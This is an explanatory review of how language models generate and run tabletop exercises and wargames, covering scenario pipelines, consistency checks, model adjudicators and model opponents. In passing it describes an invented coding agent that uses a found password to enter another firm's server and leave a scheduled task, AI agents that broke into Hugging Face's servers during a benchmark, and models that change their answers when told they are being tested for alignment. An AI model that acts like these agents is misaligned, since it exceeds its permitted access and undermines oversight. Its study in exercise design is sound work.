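The simplest method is to give the model a single prompt. Hays and White asked ChatGPT to moderate a live exercise about a phishing attack on a large university. The prompt told it to stop whenever it needed a human decision and to play the communications and personnel departments itself. ChatGPT began the exercise straight away. Afterwards they asked it to criticise the players' answers, and its suggestions included locking accounts automatically after suspicious activity.

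Hays and White also propose "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer practises every week on the system they look after. At an AI company, the person responsible for storing model weights could work through one odd alert in half an hour, without needing a lawyer to attend. This seems the most useful idea in the paper, because it avoids having to arrange meetings as well as having to draft scenarios by hand. There is little evidence for it, though. Hays and White print example prompts and replies, and say that the results approach "a similar level of apparent thoughtfulness" to months of planning. They didn't test whether the scenarios were correct or whether anybody learned from them.

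A scenario that a model makes up during the conversation also has no fixed facts. If a player asks what is in the logs, the model has to invent an answer, and a later answer may contradict it. Another team that starts with the same prompt may get a different emergency. *Evaluating ASCERT*, an assessment of a prototype that generates interactive cyber exercises, found that identical inputs did not reliably produce the same results. It also found some merit in this, since real attacks are unpredictable too. But variation between runs rules out the kind of comparison RAND makes between groups that have played the same scenario, unless the planner generates the script once and saves it.

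Scenarios generated from a single request also tend to leave things out. In the master's thesis *Nuclear Security*, Iob (2024) used GPT models to write drills for emergencies such as the theft of a radioactive source from a hospital. With a simple prompt, the scenarios lacked important information, including a detailed timeline. Giving the model a general structure to fill in brought them closer to human-designed drills, and prompting it to reason step by step added more detail. Today's models would probably include a timeline without being told to, but the newer systems still split the scenario into parts and generate them in order.

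### The parts and their order

For a tabletop exercise, the work divides into seven steps:

1. **Objectives.** What players should be able to do, in terms an observer can check.
2. **Backstory.** The circumstances that make the emergency believable.
3. **Hidden course of events.** What really happened and when, including things the players may never find out.
4. **Visibility.** Who could learn each hidden fact, and from what time.
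5. **Injects.** The messages that carry those facts to the players.
6. **Expected responses.** What a well-prepared player would do on receiving each message.
7. **Consistency check.** A comparison of every message and response with the earlier steps.

The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it. A planner who starts with an exciting inject, such as a ransom note, then has to invent a cause for it, and the inject may not give participants a decision to practise.

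Van Oijen and colleagues built a system that writes training scenarios for helicopter pilots in three steps. The model first turns a training need into a training design, then the design into a scenario description, and finally produces a specification that a converter loads into the simulator. A human instructor can request changes at each step.

In their demonstration, the instructor asked for two designs for practising night landings with a Chinook transport helicopter in a mountainous desert. The harder design had a confined landing zone in a valley with rocks and ridges within 50 metres, a GPS failure, and a ground team that marked the zone late or incompletely. The instructor then asked for a scenario based on this design, and had the system move it to a village near Kandahar. The new landing zone was an open dirt field surrounded by flat land and low hills. The ground team marks the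 zone in the published scenario, which doesn't mention a GPS failure or any problem with the marking.

Van Oijen and colleagues present this scenario as consistent with the design, but it has lost much of what made the design hard. Enemy fire, dust and time pressure remain, so a reader who sees only the finished scenario would find it convincing. An exercise about stolen weights could lose its difficulty in the same way. If somebody asks the model to move the story from California to France, it might also remove the hours of uncertainty that the lawyer was supposed to practise handling.

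The researchers acknowledge that it was hard to keep the steps consistent, even though they instructed the system to warn the user when a requested change conflicts with an earlier step. Having the model criticise its own output against the previous step helped, but made development take longer. The Kandahar example suggests that a planner should also check the final draft against the list of objectives by hand.

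### The Army University design

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for dividing this work between people and models. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and the US Army's Army University, began by studying how Army University's scenario team works.

That team starts from a course's learning objectives, which determine the size of the unit the students will command and what it must do, such as cross a river. The team then works out the friendly forces, followed by an enemy that will make the students do those tasks. It looks for terrain only after that, choosing a place with a river if the students have to cross one. Next it writes the "road to war", a plausible history leading up to the moment when the students take over, which can take several attempts. It writes the formal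 orders last.

Hans and colleagues turned this process into a directed graph, a diagram in which arrows show how pieces of information, which they call blocks, depend on each other. To predict where a unit will be on the third day, for example, the system needs the unit's purpose, its last known position, the map, and the list of planned reactions to particular triggers. The software uses the graph to determine what to generate first. A human author can use it to see what to recheck after a change, since adding a river affects every block that depends on the terrain.

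One language model, the orchestrator, manages the work. It identifies what information is needed, sends a question to a helper model, and uses the reply to choose the next step, going back if the reply doesn't fit. Each helper answers only from the documents for its own block. In the experiments, the orchestrator and helpers all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Maps caused the most trouble. When the researchers described the terrain in words, models confused directions and misread the layout. Full map images contained too much irrelevant detail, so the map helper draws a simplified picture showing only the places and obstacles the orchestrator has asked about. A company's equivalent of the map is the record of which people and agents can reach which systems. A short table of access rights will probably work better for a model than a long security manual.

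In the design, each block has one of three levels of human involvement. The right-hand column below adds comparable tasks from an exercise about stolen model weights.

| Who does what | In the Army design | In a weight-theft exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes alone | Restating settled facts in the formal language of an order | Turning an approved fact into a journalist's email |
| The model drafts and a person approves | Predicting where units will be on a given day | Working out who could see which log entry, and when |
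| The model only offers options | Choices that need subjective or creative judgement | Choosing the objectives and deciding what counts as a good response |

As a proof of concept, the system predicted unit positions and then wrote the section of a corps-level order that describes how the units will move and fight. Hans and colleagues chose this section because it was among the hardest they thought a model could write alone. They print the result beside a human expert's version from Pacific Pugilist, an operations order in the Pacific Aegis training scenario.

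The machine's version is fluent and refers to mostly the same units and places, but it leaves out a lot. It omits the river that the 25th Infantry Division crosses during the main attack in the human order, as well as that order's approximate dates and three numbered decision points. It also has the 1st Armored Division meet an enemy brigade that the 3rd Division fights in the human order.

Some of these differences could be legitimate choices, since two competent planners would not write the same order. Others may have come from the positions the model predicted earlier. Either way, students who received the generated order would practise a different operation. The section also belonged to the category that needs no human approval. Hans and colleagues say the example demonstrates "feasibility and accuracy", and it does demonstrate feasibility, but they did not score the text or count its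 errors. A current model might well do better than GPT-4o, though a planner would still want to check its work before removing the human from that step.

### Grounding the scenario in documents

Without information about a company, a language model will write a scenario for a generic one. Grounding means giving the model the documents and facts it must build the scenario from. For an exercise about the theft of an AI model's weights, these would include the company's incident plan, its on-call list, a description of what its logs record, and the reporting laws.

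The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which van Oijen and colleagues use in their system. Someone cuts the documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable database. When the instructor makes a request, the model extracts keywords from it, the software finds matching passages, and the system adds them to the request before the model answers. The documents were job profiles listing the missions and skills required of each kind of pilot, along with conditions that make a task harder. The system used these to identify difficulties suited to a Chinook pilot's landing exercise.

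*Applications of LLMs for Generating Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios* (Mudassar Yamin, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) describes CyExec, which uses GPT models and retrieval to generate cybersecurity scenarios about both known and new threats. The researchers treat hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a possible advantage, because an invented attack can be one that nobody has planned for. GPT models and human experts reviewed the scenarios for realism.

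A language model can safely make up the thief, the buyer or the wording of a phone call in a scenario, but made-up facts in the expected responses are harmful. For example, a model without the text of California's SB 53 could easily write that the company must report any theft of weights within 15 days, when the law requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. A planner can avoid most such errors by marking which fields the model may invent and which it must copy from a document.

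Retrieval can fail on this sort of question. Van Oijen and colleagues point out that documents are full of cross-references, which makes it hard to split them automatically into passages that make sense alone. SB 53, for example, sets its deadline in one section and defines a "critical safety incident" in another. A search for "report stolen weights deadline" might return the 15-day deadline without the definition, which excludes most thefts. Tables and figures in PDF files also cause problems. Current models can read much longer texts than 2024 models could, so it is safer to give them the full text of a short law.

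The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) recommends language models to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments that lack the staff and money to write exercises. It warns that users must provide detailed data and prompts to get useful scenarios. These governments may struggle to do that, because an office too short-staffed to plan an exercise may also have no up-to-date incident plan to give the model. The model could still write a general scenario, and discovering that the office has no current plan would be a useful result.

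Good material for grounding a scenario is often sensitive. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* suggests using smaller models that run on an organisation's own computers, but notes that larger models usually perform better.

### Fixing the facts before writing the text

Two systems published in November 2026 limit what the language model may decide. Both come from technical cybersecurity training, where players investigate a simulated network instead of talking around a table.

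Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, separates what happened from what the players see. (An SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks.) The author of an exercise first builds an incident model, a structured description of the attack:

*I* = (*V*, *O*, *D*, *R*<sub>I</sub>)

Here *V* is the set of events, *O* the people, machines and files involved, *D* the evidence, and *R*<sub>I</sub> the relations among them, such as which event caused which. A second model describes the exercise:

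*E* = (*A*, *H*, *T*, *Q*, *R*<sub>E</sub>)

The exercise *E* contains the alerts *A*, the timeline entries *H*, the learners' tasks *T*, the assessment questions *Q*, and the relations *R*<sub>E</sub> that put them in order. A set of links *R*<sub>C</sub> connects *E* to *I*, so that each alert can refer to the event that caused it. The complete description is *M* = (*I*, *E*, *R*<sub>C</sub>).

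Ordinary software then assembles the exercise from *M*. The language model only writes the descriptions of the alerts and can't change a time, an address or the order of events. Afterwards a checker confirms that each fixed value *f* it covers is the same in the finished package *P* as in the original description *M*, that is, val(*P*, *f*) = val(*M*, *f*). It also looks for broken references, events in an impossible order and questions without an answer.

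Härer tried this on a ransomware exercise with eight events and seven alerts. The checker found no errors in the correct version and caught all four errors he had planted, including an altered machine address and a task that relied on nonexistent evidence. Because he chose each error to match a check, the test shows that the checks work as designed but gives little evidence of how many mistakes they would miss.

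The test of the language model was even easier, because the model had a good text to reword. Each request included the old human-written description of the alert, from an exercise that had been in use for three years. The checker doesn't read the descriptions either, so the system would not have detected a false sentence if the model had added one.

The other system, described in *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), starts from a looser request. A language model proposes a whole training network, and software compares each proposed component with a catalogue of what is available, rejecting anything it can't match. The software then checks that the components fit together, builds the network and tests whether it runs.

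The researchers compared ScenarioForge with asking a strong model directly, using 50 requests that together specified 160 details, such as the number of machines. Given only the request, GPT-5.6 produced four networks that the software could build. An example of the required file structure raised the number to 28, a list of permitted terms to 38, and guidance on software packages to 41. Inside ScenarioForge, the same model produced 50 buildable networks and got all 160 details right. So did Qwen3.8, a much smaller model with public weights, which is encouraging for organisations that want to keep their data on their own machines.

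The comparison mostly measures the surrounding software, since the directly prompted model had no catalogue and no chance to repair its mistakes. Because of the extra work, GPT-5.6 used about 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) inside ScenarioForge as it did with the fullest direct instructions, although the median time rose only from 27 to 37 seconds. When the researchers started all the buildable networks, 47 of the 50 from GPT-5.6 and 46 of the 50 from Qwen3.8 passed the first time.

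Software can't check a tabletop exercise by building it, because no software can establish that a press officer would believe an email. A planner can still make a catalogue of the company's real teams, tools, logs and outside contacts, and require every inject to use an entry from it. A scenario in which the "AI emergency desk" takes a call would fail this check at a company without one.

*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a generator that uses logical rules and no language model, partly because earlier model-written scenarios lacked a machine-readable specification. The generator places locks and keys in the story, as a video game does, so that an attacker must overcome one obstacle before reaching the next. A tabletop exercise can borrow this structure by treating each decision as a lock and the facts a player needs to make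 it as the keys. The planner can then check that an earlier inject has given each fact to the right person.

Checking that a scenario makes sense is still harder than checking that its parts fit together. *ARCeR* (2025) uses retrieval to generate training networks. In its tests, the automatic check covered only the form of the output, and experts had to read it for meaning. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with people, adds two panels of language models. One judges whether a scenario is valid and can run, and the other judges whether it is realistic and worth using. People then check a sample. Sampling suits a benchmark with many scenarios, but a single exercise with six injects is short enough for a person to read in full.

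### A weight theft in six injects

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. An AI company that sells its model in California and the EU wants to run a half-day exercise with its government contact, an official at the national cybersecurity agency. The other players are the security duty officer, the incident lead and the company's lawyer.

The objectives come first. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* lists those of CISA's AI exercise, one of which was to assess the capabilities, needs and priorities of agencies and companies in sharing information. An observer with a clipboard couldn't say whether players had achieved that. The planner asks the model for narrower versions and chooses two:

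- Within an hour of the first alert, the incident lead restricts every account and agent that could be responsible, without waiting to learn which one was.
- The company and the government contact tell each other what they know before either has proof of a theft.

The language model then drafts a backstory in which the company released its newest model two weeks ago. A contractor maintains the storage system that holds the weights, and an internal AI agent tidies old files there at night, so both have a legitimate reason to access it.

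In the hidden course of events, an outsider uses the contractor's account at 23:10 on Saturday to copy the complete weights. The agent is working in the same system at the time and does nothing wrong. On Sunday the outsider offers the copy for sale. The scenario doesn't need to explain how the outsider got the account, because no player has to decide anything about that.

Next, the model proposes who could learn each fact and when, and the security team corrects the proposal.

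| Hidden fact | Who can learn it | Earliest time on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| A very large transfer left the model store on Saturday night | Security duty officer | 09:00 |
| The contractor's account and the internal agent were both active at the time | Incident lead | 09:30 |
| Somebody is offering a copy of the company's model for sale | Government contact | 10:15 |
| The transfer contained the complete weights | Incident lead | 12:00 |
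| An outsider used the contractor's account, and the agent was not involved | Nobody | At the debriefing |

In the last row, players have to act throughout the exercise without knowing whether a person or an AI system took the weights. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario answers the equivalent question halfway through.

The model can now write the events list.

| Time | Recipient | Inject | Expected response |
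|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Security duty officer | An automatic alert reports a very large transfer out of the model store on Saturday night | Preserves the logs and calls the incident lead within 15 minutes |
| 09:30 | Incident lead | Security reports that a contractor's account and an internal AI agent were both active in the store during the transfer | Restricts both, and tells the team that the cause is unknown |
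| 10:15 | Government contact | A foreign partner reports that somebody is selling a copy of the company's model, and asks not to be named | Calls the company, passes on the report without the source, and asks what the company has noticed |
| 11:00 | Lawyer | The chief executive asks whether the company can wait for proof before telling any authority | Records when the company first suspected a theft, explains the five-day deadline in the EU code, and advises telling the government contact now |
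| 12:00 | Incident lead | Security confirms that the transfer contained the complete weights | Tells the government contact promptly, including what is still unknown |
| 13:00 | Incident lead and government contact | A minister's office wants to know by 13:30 whether the company can disable the stolen copy | Agree on an honest answer: it cannot, and the thief may already have passed the copy on |

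Suppose the model's first draft of the 09:30 message had read, "Security reports that the thief used a contractor's account while an internal AI agent was working in the store." The time, recipient, account and agent are correct, so a checker like Härer's would pass it. But the incident lead would learn from the word "thief" that a person was responsible, which nobody should learn until the debriefing. A sensible player would then block the contractor and leave the agent running. The first objective would fail because of a word in the script, and the after-action report might blame the incident lead.

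A model can easily make this mistake if its prompt contains the whole hidden story and it has to write as somebody who knows only part of it. To find the error, the planner has a second model split each message into separate claims and look each one up in the visibility table. The draft makes three claims. Two of them, that the account was active and that the agent was active, are available to security by 09:30. The third, that a thief used the account, is not available to anyone that day, so the model has to remove it. The result is the version in the events list. Härer proposes a similar check on claims in generated text as future work.

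The planner also has to check the expected response, where a model that wrote "thief" in the message may well have written "blocks the contractor's account." If the planner corrected only the message, observers would still mark players down for also restricting the agent.

Preventing the error is better than finding it later. The software can give the model that writes each inject only the facts that its recipient could have by that time, much as each of Hans and colleagues' helpers answers from its own documents. But a model without the whole story may fill a gap with something that contradicts that story, for example by having the alert arrive on Sunday. The claim check, which uses the whole story, is therefore still necessary.

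People at the company can approve most of the events list. The lawyer should confirm the 11:00 response, and the security team should confirm that its logs could show what the 09:30 message reports. The 10:15 response is harder to check, because the company's documents don't show what an official may pass on from a foreign partner. The model will write something plausible whether or not the agency's rules allow it. Someone at the agency has to correct that line, and if the official could not call before the afternoon, the planner has to change the visibility table and rerun the checks on every later inject.

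## Language models that run the exercise as it unfolds

At 09:30 in the weight-theft exercise, the incident lead might disconnect the whole model store from the network instead of restricting two accounts. That decision is defensible, but the script doesn't cover whether customers would lose the service or whether security could still read the records it needs for the noon message. A human facilitator would have to improvise or overrule the player. RAND avoids this problem by giving every group essentially the same second turn. A language model could instead write the missing details in seconds.

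A model can take three roles in a live exercise. As control, it plays the outside world, releases injects and determines the consequences of each decision. As an opponent, it plays the thief or the rogue agent. It can also stand in for an absent participant, such as the company's lawyer.

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames and sorted games by how much freedom players and adjudicators have. In chess, neither has any freedom beyond the rules. In a discussion-based exercise, players may propose anything, and the adjudicator may give any plausible response. Few researchers had tried to automate such exercises, which wasn't practical before language models.

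### Snow Globe

One of the first attempts was Snow Globe, a free program that Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built from three kinds of software agent:

- A **player** agent receives the story so far, a written persona such as "lawyer" or "data scientist", and a question about what it does next.
- A **team** agent writes nothing itself. It collects an answer from each member and has a designated leader combine them.
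- The **control** agent calls on the players and decides what happens. It can also write the opening situation and the injects, and answer questions afterwards, such as whether anybody consulted a lawyer.

A person can take over any of these roles through a web page that displays the prompt the model would have received.

The agents learn about the game from the history, an ordered list of text entries. They can all share one history, or each can have an incomplete copy, which keeps some information secret from some of them. In an AI incident, for example, the press officer's copy would leave out the security team's messages. The history contains only what somebody has already written, so if a player asks about a log that no entry mentions, the model has to make up the log's contents.

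Players state their plans without seeing each other's. To adjudicate, the control agent is then instructed to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month, or whatever period the game uses. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" could produce events that neither player had planned. In their sample game, leaders of a breakaway province then defected to the other side.

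The most common faults were repeating earlier results and making up plans that the players had never stated. Another weakness is that the instruction asks for a coherent story, not a judgement on whether each plan works. In the sample result, both leaders carry out their plans and nothing they attempt clearly fails. An incident exercise needs failures, such as an agent that keeps running after a player revokes the wrong password.

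Hogan and Brennen also simulated HAIWIRE, an existing tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which participants draw a random incident and then random injects. One model player stood in for the whole group. In its incident, a chess-playing robot broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament. The model responded with six measures, including an apology, an investigation, a possible recall and better safety training. In the first inject, employees were furious that they had learned of the accident online or from outsiders, and the model proposed open forums, press releases and communication training.

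The first answer avoids the hard decisions, such as whether the company's other robots may keep playing that afternoon, though it covers a lot of ground and Hogan and Brennen call it well-rounded. A good facilitator would have pressed for a decision, but HAIWIRE moves on to the next card. The simulation took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. A planner could use such runs to find injects that provoke only generic replies, though a larger current model would probably do this better.

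### What the persona test shows

To test whether personas matter, Hogan and Brennen invented two nuclear-armed countries that claimed the same province. They told a "dove" leader to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" to pursue a national goal "even if it requires starting a war". They ran each pairing 20 times, with each move representing a year. Armed conflict broke out in one of the 20 runs with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

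The jump to 14 is too large to be due to chance, so a planner can make a model opponent more or less aggressive by describing its character. The difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. The hawk's instructions also mention starting a war, so the test partly measures whether the model follows instructions. The test provides no evidence that real leaders with these attitudes would fight at similar rates. Hogan and Brennen also warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

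An earlier experiment found no such effect. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and saw no significant difference in the team's choices. But they had one model write the whole team's conversation and then pick from a list of actions, while Snow Globe prompts each leader separately and accepts any plan. Either difference could explain the different results. A planner who wants a reckless thief should therefore run the prompt a few times before the exercise to check whether the thief acts recklessly.

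### How much a model's rulings vary

Wargamers have disagreed for about two centuries over how to adjudicate. In the 1820s, Kriegsspiel umpires used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) compared these two approaches with a mixture of them and with a panel of four language models that each judge freely. The test used an exercise based on a real case from July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark got into Hugging Face's servers.

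Epstein took 378 scripted player actions from nine games. Each action came with a stated chance of success and reasons for and against, which the adjudicator turned into a target for a 20-sided die. He kept every die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator. He then had two of the models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on the same actions again.

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again |
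|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A rulebook, from the player's stated chance | None, since a rule always gives the same answer |
| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, but a model may adjust the result within limits and must give a reason | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | A model alone | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Panel | Four models, using the median | Not tested |

In one case a player gave an action a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini ruled freely, it set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

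The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight. A planner who checked only the success rate would have missed most of these changes.

The changes also affected one of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. The count rose or fell each time Epstein repeated a model's rulings. The finding depended on only 15 rulings. An after-action report that presented it as a lesson about AI agents would partly be reporting random variation in the adjudicator's rulings.

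Control staff also can't rely on a model to flag a hard case. The panel's members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any member gave was 0.56. Wide disagreement within the panel didn't identify the rulings most likely to change either.

Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same actions, so his results show how consistent the rulings were, but not whether they were correct. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it starts from the player's own estimate, so an overconfident player gets an easier target. The test also covers only one exercise, run on software from his own organisation, the Long Game Project. He recommends recording the reason for every ruling, having a person audit a sample, and counting how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

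### One turn with a misbehaving agent

The following turn is invented and uses the semi-rigid method. A company sells a coding agent that runs on its own model. At 10:00 the players learn that one customer's agent found a password in an old file, logged in to another firm's server and changed settings there. The planner has already fixed three facts that the players don't know:

- The agent runs on the customer's machine, but every step it takes requires the company's model.
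- It has left a scheduled task on the other firm's server, which will change the settings again at 10:45 without using the model.
- The only full record of what it did is on the customer's machine.

In the script, the incident lead is supposed to phone the customer and ask it to stop the agent. Instead, she first cuts the customer's account off from the model, then asks the customer to save the records. She estimates that this request has a 70% chance of success.

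| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the block | The agent stops at 10:05. The scheduled task remains in place. | Software, from the fixed facts |
| Target for saving the records | A 70% chance means the die must show at least 7. | The rulebook |
| Adjustment | The model subtracts 1 from the roll, because the customer has lost a service it needs and wants to rebuild the machine quickly. | The model, with its reason on record |
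| Result | The die shows 7, which becomes 6. The customer has wiped the machine without saving anything. | The die |
| Next inject, 10:50 | The other firm's security chief phones: "Our settings changed again five minutes ago. Is your agent still running?" | The model drafts it and a person releases it |

The inject tests whether the players understand that stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. A well-prepared incident lead would answer that the agent has made no calls to the model since 10:05, and that the firm should look for scheduled tasks on its server.

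A person on the control team should check the turn before the players hear the result. Suppose the model's summary begins, "The company warned the other firm and blocked the customer's account," but the players never decided to warn the other firm. Hogan and Brennen describe this fault. If nobody caught it, the evaluators would credit the team with a decision it never made. The controller can catch it by comparing the summary with the list of decisions the players stated.

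The model's one-point deduction also needs attention because it reversed the outcome. Under the rulebook alone, a roll of 7 would have saved the records. Software can flag every ruling where this happens, so the controller doesn't have to review the rest. If the customer's contract requires it to preserve records, the controller might reasonably cancel the deduction.

Finally, the rest of the events list may no longer fit. If the customer was due to send the agent's records at 11:15 and that no longer makes sense, control has to replace that inject and the response the evaluators expect. A model can search the list for conflicts, but a person should choose the replacement because it has to serve the same training objective.

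An exercise purely for training could also omit the die. The planner might decide that losing the records gives the players better practice, and rule that they are gone. The die and the fixed rules matter more when an organiser wants to compare how several groups handled the same incident.

### A model as the opponent

Red Kraken, the CSIS agent that played China, only had to divide tokens among ten targets. The National Security Institute at George Mason University had already tried a freer opponent in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the wargame, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries.

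The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. Each turn, the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority, and the alliance took no action if they could not agree. The model received the same scenario information and produced one national decision per turn. Its prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation. A gamemaster checked for obvious errors but did not rewrite the model's moves.

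The model put pressure on the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. This split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

Russia experts who reviewed the game afterwards found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate, emotional step, and it escalated in measured stages where they expected sudden swings. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. The simulated state also lacked the real one's delays, corruption and bad internal reporting.

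The model also made factual mistakes. It cited the SOLAS convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", until the Latvian attaché pointed out that SOLAS doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. Both errors reached the players despite the gamemaster's review. Wolfe proposes adding a separate fact-checking step and having the model explain which alternatives it rejected and why.

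An exercise about stolen weights could have the same problem if the thief never makes a mistake. A planner can limit the thief to the resources of the European Commission's non-state attacker, and add a failed login or an argument over the price. How realistic the George Mason opponent was overall is still a matter of opinion, because no human team played Russia in the same game for comparison.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has built two systems that give language models different amounts of freedom. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* describes the first, GenWar, as a translator. A commander says in plain English what to simulate, and the model turns this into inputs for AFSIM, an established military simulation. AFSIM calculates the result and rejects nonsensical inputs, such as landing aircraft on the moon. According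 to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, results arrive in about a minute. The laboratory still values slower studies, which take three to 12 months and go into far more detail.

The second system, SAGE, has no such simulation controlling the game. Language models can play officials at a National Security Council meeting, their staff, the adversary's leaders or the adjudicator. When models play every role, the game "loves to go off the rails", the laboratory's James Miller told a conference. He thinks even odd outcomes can give people ideas, and a user can run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. SAGE's more immediate use is to let one person practise without assembling a group.

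An AI company has exact records of which accounts and agents can reach which systems, and software can use these to determine whether a block works, as in the invented turn above. The language model can write the phone calls, since the company has no simulator like AFSIM to predict how a journalist or a minister will react.

Kevin Mather, one of the leaders of the GenWar work, distinguishes how well a model opponent can replicate a real adversary from how well it can replicate the people who usually play the adversary in exercises. The second question is somewhat easier. In early 2026 his group was still working on both.

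### A model as a teammate

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game about responding to cyberattacks, into a browser game in which one person can practise with a full team. Language models play the other defenders and narrate the attack. Another model acts as a tutor and answers questions using a collection of about 70 web pages. The team's captain watches at first, then asks questions and gives clues, and reveals the solution only at the end.

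Ordinary software, rather than the models, decides whether an action works. It draws four hidden attack cards and rolls a 20-sided die each turn, with success at 11 or higher. A roll of 1 or 20, or three failures in a row, triggers an inject. These rules keep the game consistent, but the roll doesn't depend on whether a decision was well argued or a guess, so the player has to get that feedback from the model teammates.

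Anwar and Liu tested AgentBnB on four graduate students. The students rated how likely they would be to use each version to prepare for a job interview, giving AgentBnB an average of 4.25 out of 5 and the physical cards 2.25. These ratings are weak evidence about which version teaches better. The students did not play with the cards in the study, and the question stated that the card game is designed for groups and needs a human facilitator, a disadvantage for someone preparing alone. All four answered the three knowledge questions correctly, so the questions could not detect learning. One student failed the attention check, and the pilot had no control group. The pilot shows that the software works and that a few people liked the idea of practising alone.

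### How closely models play like people

If a model plays the missing lawyer, the other players will be practising with a stand-in that may not behave like a lawyer. Lamparth and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of models with human players. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China, and simulated the same game with three OpenAI models. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on nine.

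The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". This would be a serious fault in a rehearsal, because a real lawyer and a real security chief often want different things in the first hour. The researchers expected more capable models to produce better discussions.

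*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. The models received the same briefings and lists of actions as groups of graduate students who had played four crisis simulations. Depending on the model, they chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

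Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students roughly 17% to 33% of the time, and second-round agreement was not much better than that. Part of the drop from the first round may be due to the mix of scenarios, because the simulation with the highest agreement, a wildfire in the United States, had only one round and so wasn't included in the second-round figures. That simulation is also the most like an AI incident, since companies and public agencies were responding to an emergency. Models may imitate people better there than in a contest between states, but one round can't show whether they would keep doing so as the emergency developed.

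The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. This might suit a model playing a public official, but one playing a thief needs firmer instructions.

Other experiments have found similar gaps in simpler tasks. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, where each player divides limited resources among several contests, much as in the game CSIS used. The models' strategies were plausible but poorly matched to what their opponents tended to do. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that models and people differ systematically in how they choose between risky options, and advises caution when models stand in for people.

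A model's behavior can also change sharply with details of the game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. AI incidents involve many deadlines, so a model opponent that a planner has tested without a deadline may behave very differently in the actual exercise.

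Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. Chupilkin did not study AI-incident exercises, but if the same happens there, a model told that it is playing a rogue agent in a safety exercise might act less aggressively than a real rogue agent would.

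### What play by models can teach

Payne calls simulation with models a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study how people think under pressure, whereas a game between models provides data about models. They consider the debriefing an essential part of a wargame because that is when players explain how they reached their decisions.

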